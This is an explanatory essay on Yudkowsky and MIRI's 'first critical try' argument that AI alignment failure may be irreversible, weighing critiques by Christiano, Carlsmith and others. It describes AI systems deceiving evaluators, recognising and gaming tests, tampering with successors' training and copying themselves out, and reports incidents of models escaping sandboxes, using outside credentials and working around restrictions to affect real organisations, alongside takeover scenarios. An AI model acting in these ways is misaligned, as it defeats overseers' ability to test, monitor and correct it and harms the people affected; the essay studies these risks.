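# Yudkowsky and MIRI on the first critical try: the claim that AI catastrophe is decided at one irreversible point

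## What the claim says: a failure that cannot be retried

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that humanity will have to succeed the first time it tries to align an AI capable of killing everyone. To align an AI is to get it to pursue aims that its makers would accept, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. Yudkowsky calls the first attempt with such an AI the "first critical try". Engineers usually build something, watch it break and build it again, but on this view a failure with sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody alive to try again.

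Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, a California nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with general ability at or above the human level) to kill everyone. He takes two ideas for granted and refers readers who doubt them to other sources. "Orthogonality" means that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable AI need not care about anything humans value. "Instrumental convergence" means that power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AI could have reason to push people aside even if it bore them no ill will. The critical-try argument depends on both ideas. Yudkowsky assumes that a misaligned AI would act against people once it could, and then explains why such an AI would be an unrecoverable mistake.

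### Item 3 of the 2022 list

The argument proper is the third item. People must get alignment right, Yudkowsky writes, on the first critical try at running an AI at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, by which he means a level where an unaligned system kills everybody on Earth. Several of his examples involve a "nanosystem", or machinery built at molecular scale. In the scenario he usually gives, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the results in a beaker, and the mixture assembles itself into a tiny factory for deadlier devices. He counts as dangerous:

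- (a) an AI smart enough to build a nanosystem, whose operators have explicitly authorized it to build one;
- (b) an AI smart enough to build a nanosystem and also to get onto the internet without permission and pay a human to put the ingredients together;
- (c) an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it manages to hack;
- (d) an AI smart enough to treat humans as machinery it can manipulate, with any two-way channel to them, authorized or not;
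- (e) an AI that can improve itself enough to do (b) or (d).

He ends the list with "etcetera". The dangerous level depends on what a system could do in its situation, which includes its access as well as its intelligence, so no test score marks it. In (a) the operators give the AI access, while in (d) a conversation is enough. Cases (c) and (e) also set the threshold lower than a reader might expect, because the AI need not yet be able to kill anyone if it can build or become something that can.

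Yudkowsky says that practically all of the real lethality comes from having to get alignment right on the first critical try. He accepts that researchers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but says that once more powerful systems are running, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". If humanity could go back four years every time an AGI destroyed everything, he argues, people would learn within a hundred years which bright ideas actually worked. Another handicap, he adds, is that no authority exists to tell people which mistakes would be fatal.

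A made-up example, with numbers that are not Yudkowsky's, shows how much retries can help. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which passes one half at seven tries and reaches about 90% at 22, even though the team has not improved. Real engineers also learn from each failure, so their odds should climb faster, unless the same hidden flaw sinks every attempt. The example doesn't establish whether 10% is close to the right figure for AI. If the chance were 99% per try, retries could add at most one percentage point.

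Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment is impossible, even for human engineers. He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work in practice, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. (Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.) He compares this to the history of neural networks. Researchers used to build them with sigmoid functions, which are fragile and carry training signals badly through many layers. It took the field decades to find and adopt the ReLU, which is just max(*x*, 0) and works much better. He expects that everyone will still be using the equivalent of sigmoids on the first critical try.

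His standard of success is also low. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some huge engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would say alignment had been solved if anyone survived. This makes his pessimism stronger, because he expects present methods to fail even by that standard. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the risk below near-certain extinction, and that reducing it further to under 5% would take only slightly more effort. Engineering problems do not usually work this way, and he does not defend the claim where he states it.

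### The restatements of 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they predict that humanity will by default lose control of any superhuman AI it builds. The book's thesis is conditional on superintelligence being built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding, in the wording quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people can still prevent its creation.

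The critical try reappears in the book as a gap between two periods. A 2025 review, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, highlights a sentence in which Yudkowsky and Soares call "navigating the gap between before and after" the greatest and most central difficulty in aligning superintelligence. The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, defines Before as the period when the AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist correction. After is the period when a superintelligence, or a set of them, could kill everyone if they preferred to. Engineers have to align the AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After, in conditions where nobody could have tested it. The supplement compares this to deciding whether to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of your country. You could make him mock dictator of your town first, but the townspeople could still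 beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behavior there would tell you little about what he would do with an army.

The phrase "or a set of them" addresses the common objection that several superintelligences could police one another. Yudkowsky and Soares find such schemes implausible for other reasons too, but their point here is that people would get only one chance to make one work.

In May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in the essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He proposed replacing the term "one shot" with "irretrievability", complaining that people in AI safety kept mishearing "one shot" as a claim about sudden takeovers or the uselessness of experiments. He calls a project irretrievable if a sufficiently serious failure also destroys the means of trying again. He builds the idea up from historical cases.

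NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had foreseen such problems and built the lander to accept software updates by radio. On November 11, 1982, engineers on Earth sent an update meant to stop the battery from discharging below a minimum voltage. The new code accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The antenna then pointed the wrong way, so the lander could not receive further updates, including one to undo the mistake, and the engineers' attempts to guess where it was pointing failed. Yudkowsky concludes that the radio link made the lander easier to repair, but the lander was still just as far away, so any fault in the link left the engineers where they would have been without one. Proposals to correct a powerful AI after deployment have the same problem, since they all depend on a correction mechanism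 that the failure might disable.

The example can show only so much, though, because the lander ran well for six years despite being inaccessible. The engineers were also not reckless to change the software. One commenter pointed out that a battery of that type does not survive being fully drained, so leaving the software alone could have ended the mission too.

The other main example is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929. French planners left the forested Ardennes comparatively open because they expected a German army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give France time to move its troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes with air cover, faster than the planners had expected, and France fell. Yudkowsky then imagines French officials in 1929 rejecting a warning that they will have only one try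 at the war. They argue that France will get many tries, because there will be many clashes between soldiers and the country does not fall when one soldier does.

He calls this a fallacy of composition, which means inferring something about a whole from what is true of its parts. A founder can make many attempts at designing a good athletic shoe but usually gets only one at building the shoe company. Similarly, an AI developer may survive thousands of small failures with chatbots and coding agents, but that does not establish that the whole project of building superintelligence can survive its worst failure. This reply works against anyone who simply counts tries, but it doesn't address the separate argument that the small failures teach enough to prevent the large one.

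Commenters under the essay corrected the history. One, relying on military historians, wrote that the French never expected the Line to win a war by itself. They wanted it to force Germany to concentrate its army in one direction, so that a single battle, preferably in Belgium, would decide the war without another four years of attrition. The commenter said that the Line achieved this, but the French army lost the battle. In the commenter's view, the planners' worst error was underestimating what Germany would do with a victory, and even so France suffered less than half the casualties it had in the First World War. Another commenter gave more weight to German technique, citing the glider troops who took the Belgian fortress of Eben-Emael with a new portable explosive. Yudkowsky answered that war games had revealed the weakness beforehand, that the high command had argued it away, and that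 it was enough to lose the war.

The correction changes the example more than he admits. If the planners wanted one decisive battle, they chose to risk the war on it because they thought France could survive a defeat. Whether a failure is irretrievable depends on whose loss is counted. The essay makes the same point about Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in the 1990s. The mission was the only chance for the scientists who had staked their careers on it, but humanity as a whole carried on. France, too, had allies who could liberate it. Extinction leaves no outside party, so it fits the definition better than any of the precedents.

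### What makes a try critical

This definition is very broad. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who examined the idea in 2024, observes that any action resting on an assumption is a critical try with respect to that assumption if its being false would lead to a failure one regards as critical. Drinking from a bottle of water is therefore a critical try with respect to the assumption that it contains no deadly poison. You would not learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. A small experiment near a supervolcano could also be a critical try. By definition, the victims of an existential catastrophe cannot learn from it, so calling something a critical try means only that failure would be final, and the probability of failure has to be established separately. A commenter on the 2026 essay reached a similar conclusion from Yudkowsky's own example, pointing out that Germany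 also had only one try in 1940 and its plan worked.

Carlsmith ties the critical try to the first point at which AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could overpower all of humanity if it tried. He distinguishes several forms of this advantage, some involving many AIs. Until that point people are safe because the AI could not win, but afterward their safety depends on it choosing not to try. This seems the clearest version of the threshold in item 3. People won't necessarily know when they have reached it.

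The word "first" is also disputed. One critic points out that the first general AI systems already exist and are far too weak to disempower anybody, so humanity will probably have many tries at aligning general AI before any system is that strong. If "first try" just means the last system anyone builds before humans lose power, the critic says, it would be better to call it a last try. This is a fair complaint about ordinary usage. In the comments under *Irretrievability*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested a reading that avoids this objection. A try is "first" to the degree that it differs in important ways from every earlier one, and "critical" if its failure is already unacceptable. Launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has previously left the atmosphere is clearly a first try by this definition, while sending new astronauts to the space station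 in a capsule identical to ten that came back safely is hardly one.

On Kokotajlo's reading, there could be several first critical tries, one for each new generation of AI. More tries would then make failure more likely, because people would have to get every one right. He guesses that they would have about a two-thirds chance of getting a single one right if ordinary over-optimism were the only other problem. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of at least one failure would be 56%.

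A critical try also differs from a deadline. A commenter asked whether an asteroid heading for Earth was a one-shot problem, and if so, whether the term added anything to "extinction problem". Another replied that a try is critical when the act of trying is likely to prevent further attempts. If people can send missions to intercept the asteroid, they face a time limit, which may allow one mission, two with a chance to learn in between, or none. A shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because nobody could see whether it worked until the asteroid arrived, when it would be too late for another plan. Launching a superintelligence is also a critical try, since the system itself could stop anyone from launching another. Yudkowsky agreed that the asteroid counted as a one-shot problem without drawing this distinction. He had drawn it in his 2022 list, where he wrote that a time limit with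 unlimited safe retries, or a single critical try with unlimited time, would each threaten humanity by historical standards, and he thinks AI imposes both.

Another questioner in that thread took "one-shotness" to include being unable to practice beforehand on something similar enough. Yudkowsky disagreed, answering that war differs from police work because the country falls if the defense fails, and that the speed at which war changes is a separate matter. His 2026 term therefore covers less than "first critical try" does on Kokotajlo's reading of "first".

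The argument makes three claims that should be judged separately. Irreversibility is the claim that past some level of capability, a bad enough alignment failure leaves nobody able to try again. Several of the essay's critics readily accept this. Weak transfer is the claim that what researchers learn from AI whose failures they can survive will not apply well enough to AI whose failures they could not. If this is false, earlier experience might prepare researchers for the critical try. Concentration in time is the claim that the danger gathers around a threshold instead of building up through years of smaller losses. Irreversibility alone does not make failure likely, so the forecast that everyone dies has to depend heavily on weak transfer, and the idea that one moment decides the outcome depends on concentration in time.

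## Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

The chance of failing at the critical try depends on how many fatal problems remain when people reach it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten separate problems could each make a powerful AI lethal, and that work on weaker systems gives researchers the same independent chance of finding and fixing each one. If that chance is 99%, they fix all ten about 90% of the time. If it is 90%, they fix all ten about 35% of the time, and if it is 50%, about 0.1% of the time. Failure is equally irreversible in all three cases, so Yudkowsky's case for near-certain doom also requires that lessons from weaker systems carry over so poorly that at least one fatal problem almost surely remains.

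The illustration also shows why people can agree that researchers will learn a great deal but disagree about whether everyone dies. In it, even fixing nine problems in ten leads to failure about two times in three. Real problems would not be independent, though. A reliable way of reading an AI's intentions might fix several at once, and researchers might miss several others for the same reason.

### From safe training to lethal use

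Yudkowsky argues in items 10, 12, 13 and 14 of his 2022 list that lessons from weaker systems carry over poorly. Developers train an AI by running it, scoring what it does and adjusting it to make higher-scoring behavior more likely. In item 10, he argues that this method can't remove lethal behavior, because the output that earned the worst score would also kill the people scoring it. Developers therefore have to train systems too weak to pose a threat even if unaligned, and the resulting alignment has to survive a move to very different conditions, called a distribution shift. Yudkowsky thinks the safe range ends early, since a system much smarter than its operators might endanger them just by producing outputs that they look at.

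Item 12 is that greater intelligence changes the conditions a system operates under. A more capable system can take more actions in the world and probably has more ways of thinking. A problem that appears in such a system may be absent at the safe level, or may return after a patch seemed to remove it.

Item 14 describes a situation that may not arise until the danger is real, in which an AI sees what looks like a chance to kill and replace its programmers. Researchers can stage an imitation, but a weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it can't win, so the test has the same weakness as making Bob mock dictator of a town.

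Yudkowsky comes closest to a numerical estimate in item 13. He considers one problem, an AI that changes its outward behavior to look more aligned and deceive its programmers, and supposes that we know nothing about when it appears relative to the others. The natural guess is then that it falls in the middle, so about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after deception does. Researchers would have to study those later problems in systems that might already be deceiving them.

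The guess of one half is weak. If deception is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, the share of problems still to come is as likely to be near 5% or 95% as near 50%, and one half is only the average. Scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals, is no longer confined to thought experiments, according to Marius Hobbhahn (2026) in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies such behavior. Researchers can therefore work on real examples in systems too weak to kill everyone, which should help lessons carry over to stronger ones. But by the reasoning of item 13, if deception comes early in the order, more than half of the problems are still ahead.

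Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could deliberately provoke later problems early, but they would have to forecast all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions in the laboratory that still work afterward. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who answered the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), finds item 13 misleading. If researchers fail to solve deception, he says, they die regardless of the other problems, and if they solve it, they can then study the rest. This is a good answer to the arithmetic, but it assumes that researchers can tell whether they have solved deception or the AI has merely become better at deceiving them.

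### A space probe and a trustee

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky describes a case in which the engineers understood their problem far better than anyone understands AI. NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer mission in September 1992 and lost contact with the probe 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidizer vapors, which built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics exactly for practical purposes, but no test on Earth would have reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky says that the probe would have failed much sooner without all this knowledge, but that the knowledge still wasn't enough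 to save it.

Yudkowsky chose a failed mission, Mars Observer, as his example, and he acknowledges in the same essay that the methods used for space probes succeed more often than not. One commenter observed that better understanding of a single component could have prevented each of the historical disasters he cites, although nobody knew beforehand which component that was. Mars Observer is good evidence that careful testing can fall short, but not of how often it does.

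Yudkowsky answers that AI developers are in a much worse position than NASA was. He compares them to medieval alchemists, who had recipes that worked but did not know why. He also thinks the move to superintelligence will change conditions far more than the move from a test chamber to space. This is hard to dispute, but it is also hard to turn into a probability of failure, because some properties of a system survive large changes and others break under small ones.

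His other comparison is with a trustee. Seeing how someone handles ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, even if the person is no smarter the second time, because a person, unlike a valve, can work out when stealing is worthwhile. In the comments, Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a variable set to 1 in every test and to 0 only when live astronauts are aboard. Many other computations depend on the variable, and nobody can read the code. He adds that an AI might also change without having planned any deception, because running a whole research program would expose it to ideas and arguments that it hadn't encountered in testing.

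Kokotajlo does think people could make the situation less dangerous. They could run very realistic tests, using techniques to keep the AI from recognizing them, so that the real situation was no longer a first try. They could also add layers of monitoring and redundancy so that a failure was no longer critical. Banks do something similar when they promote an employee in stages and keep auditing the accounts. But a bank can still rely on its auditors and the courts after a theft, and neither would function after a successful AI takeover.

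### Learning something and learning enough

Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot. They already have toy models of alignment failures, and they have standards they can't yet meet for understanding the insides of an AI, so they can measure progress.

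He thinks much of the problem is institutional. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late, and nobody will tell them which small failures resemble the large one. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less. This is a large concession, because a lesson that researchers have learned but companies have ignored doesn't help at the critical try.

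In 2026, people also disputed whether Christiano had described Yudkowsky fairly. In the comments under *Irretrievability*, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, collected remarks by Christiano and several others and said that all of them, to varying degrees, attacked a straw man. On his reading, Yudkowsky had never presented the first critical try as being in conflict with learning by experiment. Another commenter compared the critics to a man who hears his partner ask whether they will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and accuses her of downplaying the importance of revenue.

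Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that the disagreement must then be about how much transfers, and that nothing in the essay establishes the amount. Sam Marks, whose old comment Habryka had quoted, agreed. He expects preparation with weaker AIs to shift the overall probability of catastrophe substantially, and complained that Yudkowsky seldom engages with the most plausible reasons for expecting this.

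Habryka is right about the wording, since item 3 allows for learning from weaker systems. But Yudkowsky is so negative about the value of such learning elsewhere in the list that Christiano's paraphrase only mildly exaggerates his view, as a commenter who reread the text concluded. Whether the paraphrase is accurate doesn't settle Greenblatt's question. Yudkowsky's analogies show that there is a gap between test and reality, and Christiano's examples show that researchers can learn something across it, but neither shows how large the gap is.

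### Many small steps

The trustee comparison goes from ten dollars to a billion in one jump. Christiano argues in his ninth disagreement that AI developers don't have to make such a jump, because they can keep training as intelligence gradually increases. Yudkowsky expects sharp capability gains, which would remove the intermediate steps.

A reviewer who graded the 2022 list point by point in 2026 thought that events had favored Christiano. The reviewer argued that developers only had to handle the change from roughly GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then the change to GPT-5.5, so the methods that aligned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, didn't need to work on GPT-5.4. The reviewer considered items 10 and 12 true as stated, but complained that the argument relies mainly on phrases like "far out-of-distribution" without specifying how far is too far. The reviewer also acknowledged that the step-by-step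 plan might not work, depending on how powerful a system developers can build before their methods stop controlling it.

Commenters objected that equal steps in capability need not be equal steps in danger. One described a series of future models, each slightly better than the last, in which the safety methods keep seeming to work. Then a model that is no bigger a step than the others fakes its tests until the company deploys it internally, tampers with the training of its successors and copies itself out. This is the problem from item 14 in a gradual setting, and it seems the best reply to the small-steps argument, because a slightly better model can be the first with a real chance of winning. Another commenter cited OpenAI's o3, which some users found prone to lying, as a small step that had already gone wrong. OpenAI has since improved on it, so the example also shows a developer recovering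 from a bad step.

Christiano's seventh disagreement gives another reason to value the intermediate steps. He expects AI to become useful for research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and he thinks AI that can double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research. Much of this has come true. Hobbhahn reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026, but he cites the figure as evidence that capabilities are outpacing alignment.

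A researcher who reviewed Christiano's reply had suggested that this might happen because precise goals may be much easier to write down for AI research than for alignment research, which would make training data easier to produce. The researcher also believed that experiments are most valuable when people have a solid theory for interpreting and extrapolating the results, and saw no such theory in AI. The researcher expected people to learn some things, but perhaps not enough in time. Yudkowsky agreed with the worry but denied wanting to solve the problem on paper instead. He thinks that guessing the answer is impossibly hard even with some safe tries on weak systems, and that humanity should stop and find ways to augment human intelligence first.

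In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman proposes a version of the trial-and-error plan in which developers run many largely independent checks for misalignment, retrain the model whenever a check finds something, and repeat. But he expects the plan's key assumptions to start failing once AI is substantially superhuman.

### Evidence from 2026

One recent result supports learning by trial and error. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off, and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026, in "Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior", that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

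But the newer model may have known it was being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. It could have considered this without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a narrower measurement, in which Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examine each transcript of a behavioral audit. A judge then scored from 1 to 10 how far awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices. A score of 6 or higher meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and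 32% for three earlier models.

This looks like the trustee problem, and it is growing. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could be due to a model that is better at recognizing tests. How much is unknown because, as cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of in which direction or by how much test awareness changes behavior.

Tests can exaggerate a danger as well as hide it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A model that believes it is in a test may do things that it would avoid if it knew the consequences were real.

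The same incidents show how much learning from failure depends on noticing it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The fourth case could be found late only because it had left a record and people were still able to look for it.

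AISI had its own accident with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and rethought the tests' design. It had resumed most of its testing by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic reacted similarly that month after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations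 and internal use", it said it had suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

These failures were survivable, and people learned from them quickly, much as Christiano would hope. But the changes mostly improve containment, and Yudkowsky's dangerous level begins where an AI can get past containment and do something irreversible. The failures may also be the wrong kind to learn from. In a document covering Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that the misbehavior its monitoring caught was aimed at completing the user's task, not an independent goal, and that it found no long-term strategic deception. This is reassuring about the model, but it also means that researchers have had much more practice with overeager assistants than with AI trying to take control.

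Monitoring may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties of new models that let a second AI catch their misbehavior by reading their actions and written reasoning, and found that many of these properties were weakening. AISI had warned in May 2026 that this was likely, so researchers can evidently foresee some of the problems item 13 requires them to. But some of the properties were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated, and researchers will need these properties to learn from the next generation of models.

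Anthropic already relies on experience with earlier models when it judges whether its current ones are safe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that this experience makes unknown severe misalignment unlikely in the current models. The company lists as one limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

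## When the danger falls and how fast it passes

Yudkowsky's argument implies that the risk of extinction is concentrated at the time when AI first reaches the critical threshold, the level of capability at which a misaligned system, or group of systems, could succeed in taking over. Before then, the risk is close to zero, however badly aligned the systems are, because every AI is too weak to overpower humanity. If the AI that reaches the threshold is misaligned, everyone dies and no later risk remains, but if it is aligned, the later risk depends on what people do afterward.

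Risk analysts often use a hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period if it has not happened already. Some invented numbers show how much the rate's pattern over time matters. If the hazard rate is a steady 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe within *n* years is 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 10% in ten years and 50% in seventy. Suppose instead that all the danger lies in a single crossing, which carries a 50% risk and is 70% likely to happen within ten years and certain within seventy. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, in ten years and 50% in seventy.

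| | Steady 1% a year | One crossing with a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the first 10 years | about 10% | 35% |
| Risk over all 70 years | about 50% | 50% |
| Risk still ahead after 10 safe years | about 45% | 50% if people know the crossing is still to come, about 23% if they can't tell |

The last row affects how to interpret the evidence of recent years. If people know that they haven't yet crossed the threshold, ten safe years don't lower the risk, because nothing in those years tested it. If they can't tell whether they have crossed, survival is mildly encouraging. Out of 100 such worlds, 35 end in the first decade, 35 cross safely and 30 have yet to cross. Half of those 30 fail later, which is 15 of the 65 survivors.

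In this simple model, people can lower the risk over any period by making a crossing less likely to happen in that period, or less likely to go badly if it does.

### How long each stage lasts

Several items in Yudkowsky's 2022 list concern how much time people would have. In item 1, he cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He infers that AGI won't stop at human ability or learn at human speed, and that people won't by default have enough time to react. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so a program can play an enormous number of games in a day. An AI that had to wait for laboratory results would learn more slowly.

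In Yudkowsky's example of an attack in item 2, the AI's tiny machines spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams, hide there and strike on a timer. He thinks losing to a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second.

In item 15, Yudkowsky argues that a sharp gain in capability could break many safeguards at about the same time. His precedent is human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. Farming arrived roughly 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human capability, he writes, and did not immediately separate what people wanted from what evolution had selected for. Contraception and much other technology then came in one burst, too fast for natural selection to respond. Developers facing a similar burst would have to solve several alignment problems at once, with little chance to learn from one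 before meeting the next.

In item 4, Yudkowsky predicts that within two years of one developer reaching the threshold, five more will be able to destroy the world, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He doesn't derive either number. If each of the five independently had just a 10% chance of killing everyone, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did.

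Yudkowsky argues in item 5 that a cautious developer can't solve the problem by building only weak AI. A sponge is very safe, he notes, but building one would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. In item 6 he calls for a "pivotal act", a single large action, done with an aligned AI, that stops anyone else from building a lethal one. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it to indicate roughly how much power the act would take. He adds in item 7 that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe, because an AI that could stop every rival would be dangerous if misaligned. On this view, the first developer to reach the threshold would have to carry out a pivotal act with a dangerous system, within perhaps two years.

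In the fifth disagreement of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act. He argues that aligned AI could shorten the dangerous period in several ways, none decisive alone. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up opportunities that would otherwise have let an unaligned AI grow explosively. He also points out that a company able to destroy everyone's chips could dictate a new world order, so governments would be right to treat it as a threat to their existence. His alternative seems much less reckless, but it needs aligned systems to stay ahead of unaligned ones long enough to do this work.

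### The takeoff debate

How long that is depends partly on takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. *Foom & Doom 1* sketches the extreme case, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months, using very little computing power.

Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff against the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 and against Christiano in 2021. Scott Alexander summarized the second debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Christiano predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. People would then see that something drastic was happening before it became apocalyptic, and have time to test AIs slightly below human level and get governments involved. Yudkowsky expected no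 such warning. His main forecast was that the economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

One of his reasons was that regulation would keep useful AI out of the economy until it was too late to matter. Another was that small gains in ability can produce large changes in behavior. He argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will wait to act until it can hide everything. Christiano's third disagreement is partly an answer to this. He argues that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so the training should weed out systems that hold back. That would make it hard for an AI to conceal skills that developers are trying to bring out, but developers might not think to look for every dangerous skill.

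Much of the debate was about chimpanzees. Human brains are broadly similar to theirs and only three or four times larger, yet humans went to the moon. Yudkowsky concluded that a modest change in design can produce many new abilities at once. Christiano replied that evolution had never been selecting chimpanzees for technology, so easy improvements could go unused for a long time. AI companies select for usefulness and would adopt such improvements immediately. Alexander came to think the analogy deserved little weight. He calculated that if the history of AI ran at the same relative pace as the evolution of animals, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans would correspond to about one year, so even a gradual transition could be short.

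The two men also disagreed about AI that improves AI. Christiano argued, in his fourth disagreement, that such systems will do research much as people do and gradually get better at it, so "smart enough to improve itself" is not a crucial threshold. Yudkowsky argued that the speed of research depends on who is doing it. Minds running a million times faster than ours would experience as much time in 20.9 hours as passed between Socrates and Alan Turing, and he saw no reason why their technology should advance on our schedule.

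Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that progress can't become infinitely fast within a finite time if each round of self-improvement takes a fixed period, however large the improvements are. The length of the rounds has to shrink toward zero. If the first round took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, the total would be 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, so infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. If every round took three months, only eight would fit. Physical limits would keep real systems from completing infinitely many rounds, but eight large improvements could still be enough to cross the critical threshold.

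Although Christiano argues for gradualism in this debate, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In his reply to the 2022 list, he agrees that an AI catastrophe could well be an abrupt coup, and that AI will probably take only years, possibly months, to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable. His tenth disagreement is mainly with Yudkowsky's confidence in sharp capability gains, and he finds the claims about hard thresholds much less plausible than those about speed.

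### Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

Yudkowsky now treats speed as a separate problem. In *Irretrievability*, he points out that the German army entered France one battalion after another, but this did not give the French time to learn from the first battalion and rebuild the Maginot Line before the next. Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to their book. They think a fast takeoff is decently likely, but their argument requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us.

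Yudkowsky and MIRI are right that the speed of a takeover is separate from whether it can be reversed, since a takeover lasting ten years could be as final as one lasting a second. But their forecast that everyone dies is a further claim, and two reviewers of the book doubted that it could hold without a sudden jump.

In the review *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier argues that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one chance. Without a radical discontinuity, Collier finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that attempts to prevent it must fail. Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of the review, denied that his arguments depend on fast takeoff. Collier later conceded that the review's language about fast takeoff had been too strong, but maintained that the book's scenario needs the first AGI to be radically different from earlier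 systems. One reader pointed out that the AI in the book's story considers improving itself but decides to wait because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem.

Collier's conclusion about the number of tries doesn't follow. Smooth progress toward the threshold gives people more practice, and more relevant practice, but they still can't retry a crossing that kills them. The objection to the authors' certainty is much stronger, because more practice should improve the odds of surviving.

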